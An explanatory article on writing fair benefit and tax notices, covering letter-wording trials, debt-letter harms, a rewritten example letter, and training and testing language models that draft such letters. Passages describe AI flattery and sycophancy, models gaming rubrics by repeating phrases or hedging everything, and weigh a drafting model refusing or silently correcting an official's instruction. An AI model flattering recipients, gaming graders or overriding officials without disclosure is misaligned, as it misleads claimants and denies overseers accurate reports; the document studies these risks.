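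The experiment covered 2,052 people. Four to five weeks later, about 51.4% of those who received the honesty letter had filed the form or no longer had to, compared with 45.8% of those who received the standard letter. The statistical evidence that the letters differed in effect is weak. An overall test for differences among the three letters gave p = .087, meaning that if wording made no difference, chance would produce results at least this uneven about 9% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%. Two narrower comparisons met that threshold, one between the honesty letter and the standard letter (p = .043) and the other between both new letters together and the standard letter (p = .028).

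Before the trial, 199 economics students imagined receiving one of the letters and rated its fairness on a seven-point scale. The honesty letter averaged 4.65 and the standard letter 4.09. Both letters gave the same news, so the difference came from the wording. However, the students faced no real penalty, and nobody measured distress.

Wenzel, in *Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters*, reports on an Australian trial of nine versions of a reminder letter, each sent to 500 taxpayers. He calls the overall evidence "weak and inconsistent". Both new styles of letter increased filing by individuals. One version that explained the tax office's actions also led to fewer accusations in phone calls to the office, but to somewhat less filing by companies and other organisations.

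In another Australian trial, people due to file their first tax return received either a friendly welcome letter or a standard letter that emphasised penalties. The two letters had similar effects, and *Trying to Make a Good First Impression* concludes that they worked mainly by providing information. The Australian results are modest evidence that a kind tone helps and better evidence that it does little harm. They do not support the view that people will ignore a polite letter.

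A benefits agency still shouldn't copy the heading. It cannot truthfully tell every claimant that it believes they are honest, and the heading would look cynical if a fraud investigation followed. The agency can show the same respect by mentioning ordinary reasons why two wage figures might differ.

### Warnings that work

Firm letters can also be effective. *You've Got Mail* (Bott, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) studied 15,708 taxpayers in Norway who had probably under-reported foreign income the year before. Some received no letter. Others received a basic letter about how to report such income, which opened with a remark about the Norwegian economy becoming more international. Another version replaced that remark with a statement that the tax office "has received information that you have had income and/or assets abroad". Further versions added a moral appeal, either to fairness or to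 the public services that taxes pay for.

*Communicating Tax Penalties to Delinquent Taxpayers* (Cranor, Goldin and colleagues, 2020) tested a change to a single sentence in letters to about 90,000 Colorado households with unpaid tax. *How to Improve Tax Compliance?* (De Neve, Imbert and colleagues, 2020) tested shorter letters in Belgium that highlighted the deadline and amount, some of which also included warnings or moral appeals.

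| Trial | Change in wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The office has information about the recipient's foreign income | 33% reported foreign income, compared with 20% for the basic letter |
| Norway | Appeal to fairness or public services | No clear change in how many people reported, but larger amounts |
| Colorado | Interest will double from 3% to 6% after 30 days | 1.6 points more people paid in full or set up a payment plan |
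| Colorado | Any penalty will grow each month | About half that effect |
| Colorado | The recipient is in a "very small minority" who have not paid | No detectable effect |
| Belgium, late payers | Shorter and clearer letter | 10 points more people paid within 14 days |
| Belgium, late payers | Penalty warning added to the clearer letter | A further 1.2 points |
| Belgium, late payers | Moral appeal added to the clearer letter | 0.7 points fewer |

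The warnings that worked gave people facts they could use, either what the office knew or what delay would cost. The Colorado sentence about the small minority came closest to a reproach, and it didn't work, although the same wording had increased payment in Britain. None of these letters called the recipient dishonest, so the trials don't show what an outright accusation would do.

When De Neve and colleagues tested reminders to people who were late filing a return, the clearer letter added 2.6 points and a penalty warning added another 2.8, a slightly larger effect than simplification. The 10-point gain among late payers shrank to one point after 180 days, because the tax office pursued everyone who had not paid, sometimes with bailiffs. Much of the benefit was therefore that people paid sooner, which still helps someone with little money considerably if they pay before the bailiffs come.

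A friendly letter can still look formal. *The Formality Effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023) compared formal and informal government letters in three American field trials with 65,172 recipients in total. The formal versions got 25%, 45% and 28% more responses. In the third trial, the letters differed only in their colours, banners and boxes. More than 84% of the researchers and officials whom the team surveyed had predicted that the informal letters would get more responses.

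In follow-up experiments, people found the formal letters more credible and more important to act on. The letters in all three trials offered something, such as a tax credit or an ambulance membership, so the findings may not apply to a benefit cut. Linos and colleagues also found that a letter can look formal without using complicated language. A benefits agency can use plain words in an ordinary black-and-white letter.

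### Payment is the wrong measure of a good letter

These tax trials counted people who filed or paid. That measure is sensible when nearly all the recipients have missed a deadline, but dangerous when the allegation may be false. In the invented case, about a quarter of the claimants with both a flag and a payroll mismatch have not been overpaid. If a harsher letter persuaded 100 more of these claimants to accept the agency's figure without a challenge, and worked equally well whether or not they had been overpaid, about 25 of the 100 would lose money they were entitled to. The agency would count all 100 as successes.

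The trials barely measured distress, though Bott and colleagues logged calls to a help centre. Of the people whose letter mentioned information about them, 13.1% called, compared with 3.6% of those who received the basic letter. Among these callers, 7.3% and 4.9% respectively reacted negatively, a difference that could be due to chance. The log would also miss anyone too frightened to open the envelope or call.

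### Evidence of harm

The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British charity, has campaigned against threatening letters from lenders. Its report *A Silent Killer* (Bond and Holkar, 2018) used a national survey of more than 7,500 people in England. The survey found that 13% of people in problem debt had thought about suicide in the past year, compared with 4% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, employment and traumatic events, the odds of suicidal thoughts were still about 1.8 times as high for people in debt.

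These figures show that lenders write to many people who are already at risk, but not that the letters put them at risk. Debt can lead to despair, and depression can make it harder to work or deal with bills. The listed adjustments do not include earlier mental illness, which may contribute to both debt and despair. The survey results also do not compare people who received harsh letters with people who received gentle ones.

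The evidence about letters comes from people's own accounts. Bond and Holkar received 205 responses to an open call for people with personal or professional experience of suicidality. Some described relentless calls, threatening letters and visits from bailiffs. One person wrote of being in hospital after a suicide attempt, hours after finding that their unemployment benefit had stopped with no explanation. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and this account cannot separate the effect of the lost income from that of the missing explanation. Responses to an open call also cannot show how common these experiences are. But respondents can identify the parts of a letter that frightened them, and a trial could then change those parts.

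The number of messages may matter as much as their tone. Murray and Bond found in *Debts and despair* that 49% of people behind on payments felt harassed by the volume of contact from creditors. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute's *Debts and despair figure 2* shows that 57% of people in arrears on consumer credit dreaded hearing from creditors, compared with 15% of people not in arrears, though some of that gap must come from the debt itself. Three polite letters in a week could still do harm, so an agency should limit how often its systems write to the same person.

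People falsely accused of owing money cannot resolve the problem by admitting the debt and paying it, as people who do owe money can. The Robodebt inquiry linked false debts to some suicides, but recipients also had to deal with debt collectors, so we cannot tell from their experience how much of the harm came from the wording of the debt notices.

### Changing the wording of default notices

British law used to require some of the wording that the charity objected to. A default notice tells a borrower that they have broken a credit agreement and what the lender may do next. Money and Mental Health Policy Institute's *More than 100,000 people in problem debt attempt suicide each year* (2018) reproduces the compulsory text, which lenders had to print in capitals or bold. The text warned of "further action" and suggested contacting a solicitor. Evans (2019), in *The FCA has given government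 the green light*, pointed out that people now read capitals as shouting, and that a borrower who reads about solicitors may think the only solution is expensive.

Since 2 December 2020, *The Consumer Credit (Enforcement, Default and Termination Notices) (Coronavirus) (Amendment) Regulations 2020* have allowed lenders to emphasise the required statements only with bold print or underlining. Notices must now open with "Important – you should read this carefully" and direct borrowers to free debt advice. Lenders must still state the breach, the deadline for putting it right and the action they intend to take. A benefits agency should likewise tone down the presentation of its notices while keeping the warning.

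There is a good case for the change, but its effect on distress would be hard to isolate, because it applied to all lenders after a six-month transition, during a pandemic that was also affecting people's finances and mental health. *Consumer Credit Act reformed to protect consumers and support modern finance*, published by the government in May 2026, announced that detailed requirements like these would begin moving into the financial regulator's rulebook, and that consumer testing would inform the new rules. These requirements include the rules on default notices, according to CMS's *Reform of the Consumer Credit Act 1974* (2026). The testing would be a good opportunity to measure whether people understand a notice, how they feel after reading it, and whether they seek help.

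### When kindness hides the decision

A language model with instructions to be gentle can make the opposite mistake. Suppose it tells the claimant:

> We know that managing a claim can be stressful, and we really appreciate everything you do to keep your details up to date. We have noticed a small difference in your information and made a little adjustment to keep things on track. There is nothing you need to worry about.

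The claimant is about to lose £100 a month and may not find out until the rent is due. The agency is also judging somebody else's budget when it uses the words "small" and "little".

Chatbots are prone to telling people what they want to hear because their makers train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate pleasant answers highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. A well-meant prompt can also leave the recipient with less information. Agarwal and colleagues found that instructing one small model to be fair made its reasons for refusing mortgages vaguer.

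People write this way too. Norway's tax office sent its basic letter to taxpayers it had selected because of reports from abroad, yet the letter opened with a general remark about the economy. It was inoffensive, but it left out the reports that had prompted it.

The problem is worse in a chat, where the recipient can push back. A claimant who types "I have never hidden anything, so this must be a mistake" wants to hear "Yes, it must be", but the model can't confirm that. It could reply, "It may be a mistake. The payroll record might be wrong or about someone else, and your May payslip would help to show that." This reply takes the claimant seriously without promising a result that the agency may not deliver.

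Extra hedging does not reliably soften bad news either, because people may take "possibly" as tact. The simplest protection is to have the software that inserts the dates and figures also put the decision at the top, so that sympathetic wording can't push it further down.

### One plain letter or several tailored ones

Bond and Holkar argue that organisations should change the most stressful parts of their processes for everyone, because many people at risk never tell anyone. An agency could easily use a language model to write a gentler letter to each person who seems vulnerable, but it is difficult to know who is vulnerable.

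Their figures support this. Of every 1,000 adults in England, about 70 were in problem debt, and about 9 of those had thought about suicide in the past year. Among the other 930 adults, about 37 had. A lender or agency that used problem debt as its sign of vulnerability would miss about 37 of the 46 people with suicidal thoughts, and 61 of the 70 people it selected would not have had any. The proportions may be different for benefit claimants, and a model with more data might do better, but it would still miss many people and wrongly select many others.

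Wrongly guessing that someone is vulnerable can itself do harm. They may be alarmed to learn from a letter that the agency thinks they are mentally ill, or may wonder which records it has been reading. If the letter for people judged vulnerable is also vaguer, those with the least energy to chase the agency will find its decision harder to understand.

The case for tailoring is still strong when the agency knows what a person needs rather than guessing. A claimant may have asked for large print, another language, contact through a relative or no phone calls. A standard letter is useless to somebody who cannot read it. Bond and Holkar themselves recommend that companies use data to spot customers at risk, though they also ask regulators to examine the ethics of this. Data might, for example, justify an extra phone call from trained staff, since an unnecessary call does less damage than a missing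 deadline.

Agencies can also respond to how much money a person will lose, which they know exactly. Bond and Holkar want the DWP to support people who face a significant loss of income. For instance, before the letter arrives, an agency could phone everyone whose payment will fall by more than half. This would reach people who have never disclosed an illness, without requiring a model to diagnose anyone.

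A reasonable rule is to vary the format, channel, timing and amount of human help, but not the decision, the reasons, the deadlines or the plain words used to state them.

### When someone in a chat shows distress

Unlike a letter, a chat system can respond to the reader's reaction, and it needs instructions for doing so. Someone who writes "This is a nightmare, I can't pay my rent" needs help with money and perhaps a pause, but someone who writes "I don't want to be here any more" may be in danger. The system should treat ambiguous remarks like the second as serious.

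When a person is distressed but there is no sign of danger, the system should respond in one sentence to what they wrote, then offer one manageable next step and a transfer to a staff member. It should stop asking for documents. It can tell the person that they don't have to finish today, as long as it also gives the real deadline.

If the person may be thinking about suicide, the conversation about the benefit should stop:

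1. **Ask directly and calmly.** Bond and Holkar emphasise that asking about suicide does not make it more likely. They are writing about trained staff, so a chat system should ask only in order to get the person help, not to counsel them alone.
2. **Give immediate help.** In Britain this means 999 if somebody is in immediate danger, and the Samaritans on 116 123 at any hour.
3. **Bring in a trained person.** The system should keep the chat open until that person has joined, and should not send the claimant back to the main phone queue.
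4. **Protect the case.** Staff should extend the claimant's deadlines where the rules allow. The system must not promise an extension that nobody has granted.
5. **Limit the record.** Staff need to know that the person is at risk. The disclosure should not become evidence about their earnings or an input to a fraud score.

This will produce false alarms, which take up staff time and may irritate people who were only exaggerating. The agency should accept a fair number of them, because missing someone in danger is much worse. It should also avoid delivering serious bad news by chat when no trained person is available to take over. For example, a system should not tell someone at midnight that their income has stopped if it can then offer only a link to the complaints page.

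### The whole letter, before and after

The agency has decided to pay the claimant in the invented case £100 a month less. A careless drafting model might produce this:

> FINAL WARNING: UNDECLARED EARNINGS
>
> Our systems show that you failed to declare all your earnings. You have been receiving money that you are not entitled to, and we will adjust your award accordingly. Giving false information is a serious offence. The great majority of claimants are honest. You have the right to appeal and must provide supporting documents.

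With the grounds, deadlines and contact details from the file, the letter could become:

> **Call us about this letter: 01632 960150**
> **Free, independent help: Riverside Advice Centre, 01632 960175**
>
> **From 1 July we will pay you £100 a month less. If you think this is wrong, please ask for a review before that date.**
>
> **Why we are changing your payment**
>
> On 10 June we received a payroll record from Harbour Café. It shows wages of £1,200 for May, before tax. You declared £1,000. We think the record is correct and is about you, so we have used the higher figure. Under rule 14 of the scheme, your payment falls by 50p for each extra £1 you earn.
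>
> A difference like this can have ordinary causes. Employers make mistakes, and people sometimes declare their pay after tax. We have not decided why your figures differ.
>
> A computer program selected your claim for a check. A member of our staff looked at the record and made this decision.
>
> **What to do now**
>
> Check the pay before tax on your May payslip. If it is £1,000, or if you never worked at Harbour Café, call us and ask for a review. You can send a photo of the payslip, or a bank statement that shows your wages. If you have neither, we will ask the employer. It is our job to show that the record is right.
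>
> If the payslip shows £1,200, a review is unlikely to change our decision. Please still call if your wages have changed since May.
>
> **Your money during a review**
>
> If you ask before 1 July, your payment will stay the same until we decide. You may have to pay back £100 for each month if we decide against you. You can also ask from 1 July to 12 August, but you will get the lower payment while you wait.
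>
> If this change would leave you short of money for food, heating or rent, tell us when you call.

| First draft | Rewritten letter | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "FINAL WARNING" in capitals | The decision, amount and date in bold | The claimant learns at once what will happen, without being shouted at. |
| "you failed to declare all your earnings" | Both wage figures and where they came from | The agency has no evidence of fault. |
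| "money that you are not entitled to" | "We think the record is correct and is about you" | This is the agency's inference, and the claimant may be able to disprove it. |
| "Giving false information is a serious offence" | Two ordinary explanations | Nobody has made a finding about intent, and the threat gives an honest person nothing to do. |
| "The great majority of claimants are honest" | Removed | It implies that this claimant is not. Similar appeals did nothing in Colorado and slightly reduced payment in Belgium. |
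| "Our systems show" | Separate sentences about the program and the member of staff | The claimant can see who made the decision. The agency must leave this out if it isn't true. |
| "You have the right to appeal" | A payslip to check, followed by the deadlines | The claimant has a first step and knows what each date means for their income. |
| "must provide supporting documents" | Named documents and an offer to ask the employer | Somebody who never worked there has no payslip to send. |
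| No mention of hardship | An invitation to everyone to mention it | People can ask for help without the agency guessing who is vulnerable. |

The new letter keeps one warning, that the claimant may have to repay £100 a month. Removing it would make the letter more pleasant but could leave someone in debt. The last line also means that staff who answer the phone must have something to offer, such as an advance or a referral to a hardship fund.

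The rewritten letter's main weakness is its length. It is several times as long as the first draft, and the Belgian results support shorter letters. But De Neve and colleagues shortened letters by removing what people didn't need in order to act, and most of the sentences added here help the claimant decide whether to act. An agency that wanted a shorter first page could move the details about selection and the scheme's rule to the second page, but it should keep the decision, the wage figures, the first deadline and the phone numbers on the first.

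## Training a model to write this way

A language model that drafts thousands of letters for an agency has to word each one carefully, working from files that nobody anticipated. Its developer has already trained it on general principles about honesty and harm. The agency can add its own narrower rule and, with some models, train further on examples.

### What the developers' rules ask for

Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution*, a description of how its Claude models should behave, and uses it in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". They also rule out misleading people through selective emphasis, and count deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone as dishonest. The letter that called a £100 cut "a little adjustment" would break both of those rules.

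However, these honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts for itself. A persuasive essay written for a user is not a lie, because both Claude and the user know it is meant to persuade. A letter that Claude drafts and an official signs is harder to classify, because the claimant will take it as sincere but the agency is making the assertion. Askell and Carlsmith put help with other people's statements under their rules on avoiding harm, under which Claude weighs how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people affected are. Those rules should still count heavily against a false accusation, but they require Claude to use judgment, whereas the honesty rules come close to banning it outright.

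Claude's obligations to the claimant also depend on whether the claimant is chatting with it or receiving a letter. A claimant in a chat is a "user", and the business running the service (the "operator") must not have Claude deceive users with false information. A claimant who receives a letter is a third party, so Claude should consider their interests but doesn't follow their instructions. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. An operator may withhold some information for business reasons, so the agency could still keep private how large a discrepancy it ignores.

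OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's models should be truthful about what they are unsure of and consider the circumstances of the people affected. Businesses that build on the models direct them within boundaries OpenAI sets. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit harm from a model's mistakes.

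According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. An instruction to explain why a claimant hid their wages contains an unsupported premise if nobody has found that they did.

Both documents describe intended behaviour, and a model may behave differently. Anthropic accepts that Claude's behaviour may differ from the constitution, which covers only Anthropic's general-access models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

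The companies also restrict what customers may do. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance, migration and essential government services without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review consumer-facing output in high-risk areas such as insurance and finance, and requires the customer to disclose the use of AI. These rules require human review but don't govern how certain the wording sounds. An official can meet the review requirement by reading and approving a letter that says "you failed to declare your earnings", even if the evidence is uncertain.

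### Writing a narrower rule

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they accept that clear rules make more sense when mistakes are costly and people need to predict and check what a model does. Benefit letters fit that description. An agency could give its drafting model this rule:

> State as fact only what the file records as fact. Present an inference as the agency's view. State the decision and its date without hedging. Do not mention intent unless an official has recorded a finding and the evidence for it. If an instruction conflicts with this rule, tell the official before the letter goes out.

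The rule needs difficult examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new Spec's examples have answers that several principles would support, so they teach little about difficult cases. An agency should include files that call for firmness on one point and caution on another. For instance, if the claimant accepts that the payroll figure is right but gives an odd explanation for it, the letter should state the wages firmly without treating the explanation as a lie.

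### When the agency wants more certainty than it has

Suppose a manager adds an instruction for the invented case: "Tell claimants that they failed to declare earnings. Do not use words such as 'think' or 'may'." The manager might have a decent reason, since vague letters lead to confused phone calls. But the file contains no finding about fault, only the flag and the payroll record, which together give about a 3 in 4 chance of an overpayment.

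Better wording can resolve most of this conflict, leaving only "failed to declare" in dispute. For example, "A payroll record shows wages for May £200 higher than you declared. From 1 July we will pay you £100 a month less" is firm, true and free of the banned words.

The model could refuse to write the letter. That prevents one false statement, but the agency may still cut the payment and send an old template, or nothing. If the model refuses, it should at least make that clear. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be open about declining all or part of a task, even if it doesn't give its reasons.

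The model could instead correct the sentence. If it does so silently, the claimant gets an accurate letter, but the manager doesn't learn that the instruction was bad and may put the phrase back. The model may also be wrong, because officials sometimes know things that aren't in the file. It can avoid both problems by sending the draft with a note such as "This draft omits 'failed to declare' because the file contains no finding of fault. If there is one, please record it."

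The last option is to escalate, which means holding the letter until a named official has dealt with the disagreement. A late letter gives the claimant less notice, so the agency should delay the cut for as long as it holds the letter.

If a change of wording would make the letter true without changing the decision, the best default is for the model to correct the wording and disclose the change in a note. This depends on somebody reading the note, so a fully automatic system needs a way to stop the letter from being sent. Escalation suits disputes about facts or intent, and any instruction that affects thousands of letters. Refusal makes sense if the official has read the note, adds no evidence and still wants the accusation in the letter.

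Officials could object that they, not the language model, answer for these decisions. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as saying that a model should warn people about a mistake but leave the choice to them. A model that refuses to write one sentence can still mostly follow that approach, since the official can type the sentence and sign the letter. But a model that often refused without good reason would be making policy for the agency, and managers would be right to replace it.

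### Example pairs

The simplest training method is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce good examples. An agency or its supplier could do it as follows:

1. Caseworkers and welfare advisers assemble case files, preferably invented ones so that no real claimant's data goes into training. Each file lists the facts, inferences, decision and any finding of intent separately.
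2. They write a poor letter for each file and then correct it, noting which entry in the file justifies each correction.
3. The training software shows the model the file and adjusts it so that the words of the improved letter become more probable.

The careless and rewritten letters for the invented case would make one such pair.

If the training set contains only pairs like this one, in which the improved letter leaves out intent, the model may learn to leave it out always, even when an official has found that the claimant altered a payslip. That claimant needs to know the allegation to answer it. The set should therefore include near-identical files that call for different letters, so the model learns to base the wording on the evidence.

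### Preference training

In *preference training*, people compare two drafts for the same file and choose the better one. A common method fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each draft a score so that

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If draft A scores two points higher than draft B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 88% of the time. The drafting model then writes new letters, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred draft relative to the rejected one.

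Preference training can use the poor letters as well as the improved ones. It is also useful for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as whether a sentence about hardship sounds sincere. But the raters must see the case file, because without it they may prefer a false reason to the true one just because it is better written.

### Training against a written rubric

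A *rubric* breaks the agency's rule into items that a grader can check. The drafting model writes several letters for one file, the grader scores each letter, and training makes the drafts that score above the group's average more likely. The grader can be a person, another language model or, for dates and sums, an ordinary program.

| Rubric item | Who marks it | If the draft fails |
|---|---|---|
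| Every date and amount matches the file | Program | No reward |
| Every stated reason appears among the recorded grounds | Language model, with spot checks by staff | No reward |
| The letter alleges intent only if the file contains a finding | Language model, with spot checks by staff | No reward |
| The decision and its date come first | Program | Lose a point |
| Doubt attaches to the inference, and the decision is firm | Language model | Lose a point |
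| The letter names evidence that could change the result | Language model | Lose a point |

The first three items are conditions because training on a simple total can favour a false letter over an accurate one. Suppose a rubric has ten items worth a point each. A warm, well-organised letter that falsely alleges fraud fails one item and scores 9, while an accurate but badly arranged letter fails three and scores 7.

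*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested training with grading checklists, or rubrics, on medical and scientific questions. Training with rubrics improved medical answers more than training on a grader's single overall rating. A benefits rubric should be easier to apply in one respect, because the grader can check most items against the file.

### Rewarding honest confidence

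None of this teaches a model how sure to be. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on how language models put their uncertainty into words, and found that most relied on prompting alone and dealt only with numbers. In their own tests of five commercial models, calibration errors reached 44%. Some models' hedges and emphatic phrases closely matched how often they were right, while other models sounded surer when they were more often wrong.

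Part of the problem is the reward. If a model earns a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a guess costs nothing. The *Brier loss*, used earlier to score models' confidence, gives it a reason to be honest. For a stated probability *p* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the thing is true and 0 if it is false,

loss = (*p* − *y*)²

Suppose the true chance is *q*. The loss is (*p* − 1)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so on average it is

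*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated probability. The other term falls to its minimum of zero when *p* = *q*, so honesty gives the lowest expected loss. For a claim with only a flag, *q* is about 0.25. The expected loss is then 0.61 for a stated probability of 0.9 and 0.19 for a stated probability of 0.25.

Squaring matters because, if the loss were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, the average loss would be 0.375 for an output of 0.25 and only 0.25 for an output of 0. The model would then minimize its loss by outputting 0 for every flagged claimant, as if none had been overpaid.

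*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) added this loss to the reward in reinforcement learning. The model gave an answer and a confidence, and its reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right and the model states *q* as its confidence, the average reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. On factual and mathematical questions, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

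An agency has two extra problems. First, its training data may contain a different share of overpaid claims than its real caseload. To give the model enough examples of overpayment, analysts might train on 1,600 overpaid flagged claims and 1,600 others. The model would then learn an average chance of 50%, twice the true rate. Second, the loss must be calculated from true outcomes. If Michigan had used MiDAS's automatic findings as outcomes, a model could have become very well calibrated to those findings even where they were wrong.

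Ulmer and colleagues distinguish between a model that puts somebody else's estimate into words and one that also estimates the uncertainty itself. A letter-writing model should only put the chance of an overpayment into words, because the agency has measured it. Confidence training is more useful for the model's own judgments, such as whether two similar names in the file belong to the same person.

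### Scoring what the reader comes away believing

A model can have the right probability and still write a misleading sentence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated predictions. They therefore scored the reader's probability instead of the model's.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model wrote several passages in response to the same prompt, and the researchers used a language model to summarise them into one passage with statements of confidence. A claim that appeared in most of the passages received more confidence than one that appeared once. The researchers then trained the model on these summaries. In the second stage, a simulated reader used each new passage to assign probabilities to the answers to a related question. The model received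 a higher reward when the reader gave the right answer a higher probability, under a scoring rule that, like the Brier loss, favours honest forecasts.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. After training, it was better calibrated than versions tuned only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. Both people and software judged the results. The improvement carried over to biomedical questions and biographies, neither of which the training had covered.

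In the invented case, the method would penalize a badly chosen word. Suppose the agency has only the flag and writes, "We may have paid you too much." If readers put the chance at 60%, the expected Brier loss is (0.6 − 0.25)² + 0.19, or about 0.31, whatever the writer meant by "may". If the sentence about 1 in 4 similar cases leads readers to say 30%, the loss is about 0.19.

The simulated reader is the weak point of this training. It may not interpret "possibly" as tact, as a worried person would, and models already assign "possible" a higher probability than people do. Training would then tune the letters to an interpretation that people don't share. Real claimants are also poor test readers, because many already know what they earned. The agency would do better to recruit people who know only what the letter says and use their answers to correct the simulated reader.

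Later work could supply better targets, possibly the values that Duan and colleagues fitted to models' phrases in 2026. However, those values measure how often a model is right when it uses a phrase, not what a claimant understands by it.

### How the training can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to train a model to hedge everything. If graders reward any letter that admits doubt, the model can score well by adding "may" to every sentence, including the one that announces the cut. The habit may also spread beyond these letters. Askell and Carlsmith warn that a model with a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help, could learn that it "cares more about covering myself" than about the person. A blanket rule to hedge probably carries the same risk.

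The Brier loss is a partial remedy because it is lower for a model that uses the evidence. In the invented agency, a model that gives every flagged claim the same 25% has an average loss of about 0.19. A model that gives 75% to claims with a payroll mismatch and 16% to the rest is equally well calibrated, but its average loss is 0.14. A rubric that only looks for hedging words does not penalise a model for ignoring the evidence.

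Models can also learn to repeat the rubric's phrases. If letters earn a point for telling claimants that they can correct the payroll record, the model may write this even when there is no payroll record. Graders should check the sentence against the case file, and the training set should include cases where the usual phrase is false. Occasionally changing the rubric's wording would also help.

Models learn tone from example letters more easily than they learn accuracy, because the tone is much the same in every good letter while the facts change. A model may learn to write "A difference like this can have ordinary causes" and still invent an employer. Two drafts in the same gentle tone, one of which gives a false reason, make a useful preference pair because they differ only in their facts.

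Human raters may train a model to sound too certain. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined human preference data used in training and found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. An agency that only asked its staff which letter was better could therefore train the model to leave out doubt that the agency wanted it to express.

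Ulmer and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while speakers who hedged kept more of their listeners' trust. But raters see a letter for only a minute or two and never learn whether it was wrong. They should check each letter's accuracy against the file before they compare style, and some of the pairs they compare should come from closed cases in which a review has settled the facts.

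### What an agency could do first

These training studies used general knowledge, mathematics, science and medicine. Applying their methods to adverse notices is a proposal, as are the rule and rubric above. Studies of adverse decisions have mostly tested prompts. Arunkumar V's results support giving the model every ground, and Agarwal and colleagues' results count against a general instruction to be fair. It therefore seems better to start with a specific rule and a complete list of grounds than with training.

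An agency that starts this way will collect training examples as it goes, because each time an official corrects a letter, the agency can save the draft and the corrected version as a pair. It should read these pairs before training on them, because some officials will have changed "a payroll record shows" back to "you failed to declare", and a model trained on their corrections would learn to do the same.

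## Testing whether the messages work

After an agency gives its model a rule or trains it on corrected letters, it still has to find out whether claimants understand the model's letters. It can do this in four stages, starting with the cheapest, to catch most bad letters before anyone receives them.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Checks against the case record | Missing items, added reasons, unsupported accusations | Whether the record is true or the letter is clear |
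| Paired cases | Whether the wording follows the evidence or the person | Whether readers notice the difference |
| Tests with readers | What people think the letter means | What they would do if their own income were at stake |
| Field trials and monitoring | What real recipients do | Why some of them do nothing |

### Checking drafts against the record

The first check is whether a message includes every required item, such as the decision, the legal rule and each deadline, because a letter can make a good impression without them. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) compared 135 letters that three models wrote to persuade American insurers to approve treatment. GPT-4o's letters were the shortest and were clinically adequate, but they tended to leave out supporting evidence and follow-up plans that the longer letters included.

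The second check is for reasons in the draft that are not in the record. A second language model lists every reason in the draft, and a program compares the list with the record. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked explanations of refusals this way. The model that made their lists did not see the record, so it could not use the record to fill gaps, and it came from a company whose models had written none of the explanations. The researchers checked 100 of the lists by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

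A model that checks letters may wrongly pass more of them than it wrongly fails. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand and compared the labels with a model's. The two sets of labels led to the same verdict on 95% of the explanations, but in eight of the nine disagreements, the explanation passed under the model's labels and failed under the human ones. Staff should therefore check a sample of the letters that pass as well as those that fail.

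The third check is for claims about intent or fault. A word list will catch "concealed" and "failed to declare", but not "we were surprised that you did not mention this job". A language model can look for this kind of implied blame.

Even if a test batch of 300 letters contains no invented reasons, the true rate could still be about 1%. For an agency that sends 50,000 letters a year, that would mean 500 letters with invented reasons. The agency should therefore keep running these checks on every letter it sends.

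### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired test, the model writes two letters from files that differ in a single fact. In the invented case, that fact could be the measured chance of an overpayment, changed from 25% to 75%. The model should ask a question in the first letter but can make a provisional finding in the second. If ordinary software inserts the probability sentence, that sentence will change automatically, so testers should cover it and compare the rest. If both letters have the heading "Overpayment on your claim", the model isn't adjusting the heading to the evidence.

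The opposite test keeps the chance at 25% and raises the sum at stake from £100 to £2,000. The letter should sound no surer at £2,000 than at £100.

Audits of model-written refusals have varied details about the person but not the probability. Van den Bulck and colleagues disclosed, withheld or swapped details such as sex, race or health. When race was visible, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but 12% of white ones, that race or similar characteristics had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell from 38% to 10%.

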